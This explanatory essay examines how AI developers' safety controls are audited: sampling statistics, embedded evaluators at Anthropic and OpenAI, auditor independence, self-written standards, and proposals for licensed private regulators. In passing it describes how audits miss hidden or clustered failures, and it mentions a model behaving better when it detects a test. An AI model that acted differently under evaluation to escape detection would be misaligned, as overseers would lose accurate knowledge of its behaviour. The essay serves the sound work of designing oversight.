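If the company closes 5% of accounts late, 25 checks will find at least one late closure with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With 60 checks, the probability rises to about 95%. Rarer failures need far larger samples:

| Share of cases that fail | Chance with 25 checks | Chance with 60 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 299 |
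| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if a control failed in 11% of cases, 25 checks would still find no failures about one time in twenty. A report of "no exceptions in 25 tests" is therefore good evidence that the control doesn't fail constantly, but very weak evidence that it doesn't fail once a month.

This is enough for many purposes. A few late account closures rarely ruin a company, and a 5% error rate in expense approvals costs little. But in AI safety, a single failure can be serious. The three incidents in Anthropic's July report involved six of 141,006 test runs, and a random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of those six.

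Auditors can also miss failures that are clustered. Suppose a developer runs the same number of tests in each of 20 environments, and one environment has an open internet connection, so 5% of all runs are exposed. If the auditor draws 60 runs at random from the complete list, the formula holds and she has a 95% chance of including an exposed run. If she instead visits three environments and examines 20 runs in each, which is more convenient, she still makes 60 checks, but her chance of choosing the faulty environment is only 3 in 20, or 15%. The runs in one environment share its settings, so after the first check she learns almost nothing new from the other 19. Failures can also cluster in time. If staff suspend a control during the two weeks before each launch, an auditor who samples from a quiet month will find it working.

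Hidden failures are worse because a larger sample may not help. If someone copies the weights without creating a log entry, no sample of log entries will reveal it. Staff who know which cases the auditor will choose can correct them first. The auditor may also examine a failure without recognizing it. If she recognizes only one in five, a 5% failure rate is effectively 1%, and her 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding any failures. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also lower her chance of finding a failure.

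Auditors can partly get around these limits. They can use software to examine every record, as Anthropic did when it searched about 481 million of them, although the software finds only what someone has programmed it to look for. Instead of sampling past cases, they can also try to make the control fail, for example by requesting the weights from an account that should be refused, and they can return often. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the accountants' institute and AIUC now offer SOC 2 reports together with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter.

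### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Searching for hidden failures and choosing a sample both depend on access. On October 15, about two weeks after the accord, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. An embedded assessor works inside the company over time instead of receiving a finished model or a folder of documents.

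The accord is probably not the only reason for these arrangements. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's test incidents before the signing, and both companies were under heavy pressure after the break-ins.

METR's staff at Anthropic have employee-like access, so they can follow a problem wherever it leads, from a test result to the messages in which engineers discussed it. OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope instead. That scope can be wide, and four organizations with different skills may notice things that one would miss. But a problem that none of the four agreements covers may have no outside observer.

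Internal messages can be the best evidence of decoupling. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had called for faster testing. The newspaper relied on company emails, which an assessor would not have read if the assessment covered only the model or the settings of its test environment.

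The right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's assessors also publish independently. An unfavorable finding can therefore reach the public, which a private consultant's report usually does not. However, Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than METR, so a reader has to know who wrote a report and on what terms.

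Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information. Both have good reason to do so, since a report describing a security weakness could help an attacker. But a redaction can also remove the one detail that shows how serious a failure was. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating in each report whether the missing passages affect their conclusions.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A few weeks' delay is sensible while engineers repair a flaw. But if the report concerns a model about to be released, millions of people could start using it before they can read about the problem. It therefore matters whether an assessor can refuse.

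Anthropic compared METR's staff to the resident examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Both see daily work and not only year-end documents. But bank examiners are public officials with the legal power to demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR can write that a safeguard is inadequate, and the company then decides what to do. Long residence is a risk in both settings, because examiners who work closely with the people they examine may begin to share their views.

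These arrangements may or may not satisfy the accord's third step. The accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, as long as the outsider assesses the controls. An evaluator who measures whether a model deceives people does not necessarily learn whether the company's monitoring was running in March. The wording of the December deadline mentions only an auditor, and neither document defines "auditor".

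### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, considers the accord's main gap to be that it does not specify who is qualified to make an assessment, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the problem is real and arose in New York's hiring audits, which some employers assigned to another department.

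Auditors have reputations to protect, and almost every company in the world pays for its own financial audit, but governments have not relied on reputation alone to keep those auditors independent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, not the managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The accord's board committee only receives the auditor's reports. Any signatory could make the small change of letting its committee choose and dismiss the auditor.

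An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues left some factories under this system. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

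The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone. It is also easier to repeat a smoke measurement than a test of an AI safeguard. Still, the experiment shows that auditors can report much more honestly under different terms, and that honest audits can change what the audited companies do.

Even if a central fund paid AI assessors, they would still need a developer's permission to get access. An organization that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will not invite it back, and only a few organizations have the skills to replace it. A legal right of access, or a contract that the company cannot end early, would protect assessors better than a promise of independence.

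### Standards that companies write for themselves

Gallagher objects that an auditor can add little if a company writes itself an easy standard. This applies to the "minimum internal standards" due in January, because each company will write its own. If one company requires a person to review every alert from its monitoring software within an hour and another requires a review "where appropriate", an auditor could give both a clean report.

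The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Shared standards would make audits comparable, and the people who build these systems know best how the systems fail. But the six competitors will all have to pay to meet whatever standard they set, and they could agree on a low one. The American nuclear industry's institute, which King and Lenox contrasted with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. The Super Intelligence Force has no such power.

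Even if outsiders wrote the rules, as they do in American accounting, they would need the developers' help. As a practical first step, auditors could publish the standard they used next to the result, so readers could see whether a clean report concerned a strict rule or a vague one.

### Power's case against auditing

Michael Power went further in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that audits often provide comfort instead of knowledge. He wrote mainly about Britain, where audits had spread in the 1980s and early 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not judge a surgeon's operations or a lecturer's teaching at a reasonable cost, so they examined the organization's own system for checking its work. Power called this "the control of control". The organization had to produce the records that made it auditable.

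Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organization may set up a unit to deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before, which is decoupling. Or people may reorganize their work around the audit and spend their time on whatever leaves a record, which Power called colonization. For example, an engineer who used to investigate anything odd in the logs might now fill out a form confirming that she has reviewed them. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually ask for more auditing and rarely conclude that it was the wrong tool.

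The accord fits his description closely. The internal team checks the controls, the auditor assesses whether they operate as intended, and the board committee reads the reports. Each layer is further from the model than the one before it. A company could have all three layers without anyone testing the controls directly, for example by trying to load a web page from a test machine.

But Power's book interprets how auditing spread and does not measure what audits achieve. The Gujarat audits, in which auditors measured factories' chimney emissions, suggest that some audits do reduce harm. His criticism applies most strongly to auditors who look only at management systems, and less to those who test the safeguard itself. Even an examination of records can uncover an incident, as METR's review did with Anthropic's January break-in. Anthropic's staff would have had no reason to look if METR had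 asked only for the policy on test environments.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private organizations. Developers would no longer set their own standards or decide whether to be audited. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea comes partly from inside the industry.

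The government would first set a target, such as a maximum rate at which AI agents enter systems without permission. Private regulators would then apply for licenses by showing that their methods can meet it. Each developer would have to choose a licensed regulator, follow its rules and allow its inspections, but could switch to another. The government would supervise the regulators instead of the developers, and would withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target. Unlike the accord's auditors, a private regulator would write the rules as well as check that developers follow them.

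Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, because a regulator that can test a model accurately in two days will attract more clients than one that needs two months. But developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies illustrate this risk, since they were officially recognized and competed for business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate mortgage securities the banks had created, and many of the securities they rated highest failed.

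The defense is that a government that measures outcomes can catch a lenient regulator. This works well where harm is frequent enough to count, but badly for rare catastrophes. For those, the government would have to rely on more common events, such as agents reaching the internet from a closed environment, or on how often hired attackers get past the defenses of each regulator's clients. It would then need its own technical staff, which the proposal was supposed to make less necessary.

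Gallagher notes that no such system exists for frontier AI. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for independent verification. Six months later, it asked six companies to promise that verification voluntarily. If Congress enacted the accord's four steps unchanged, developers would be required to have an auditor, but they could still choose the auditor and write the standard.
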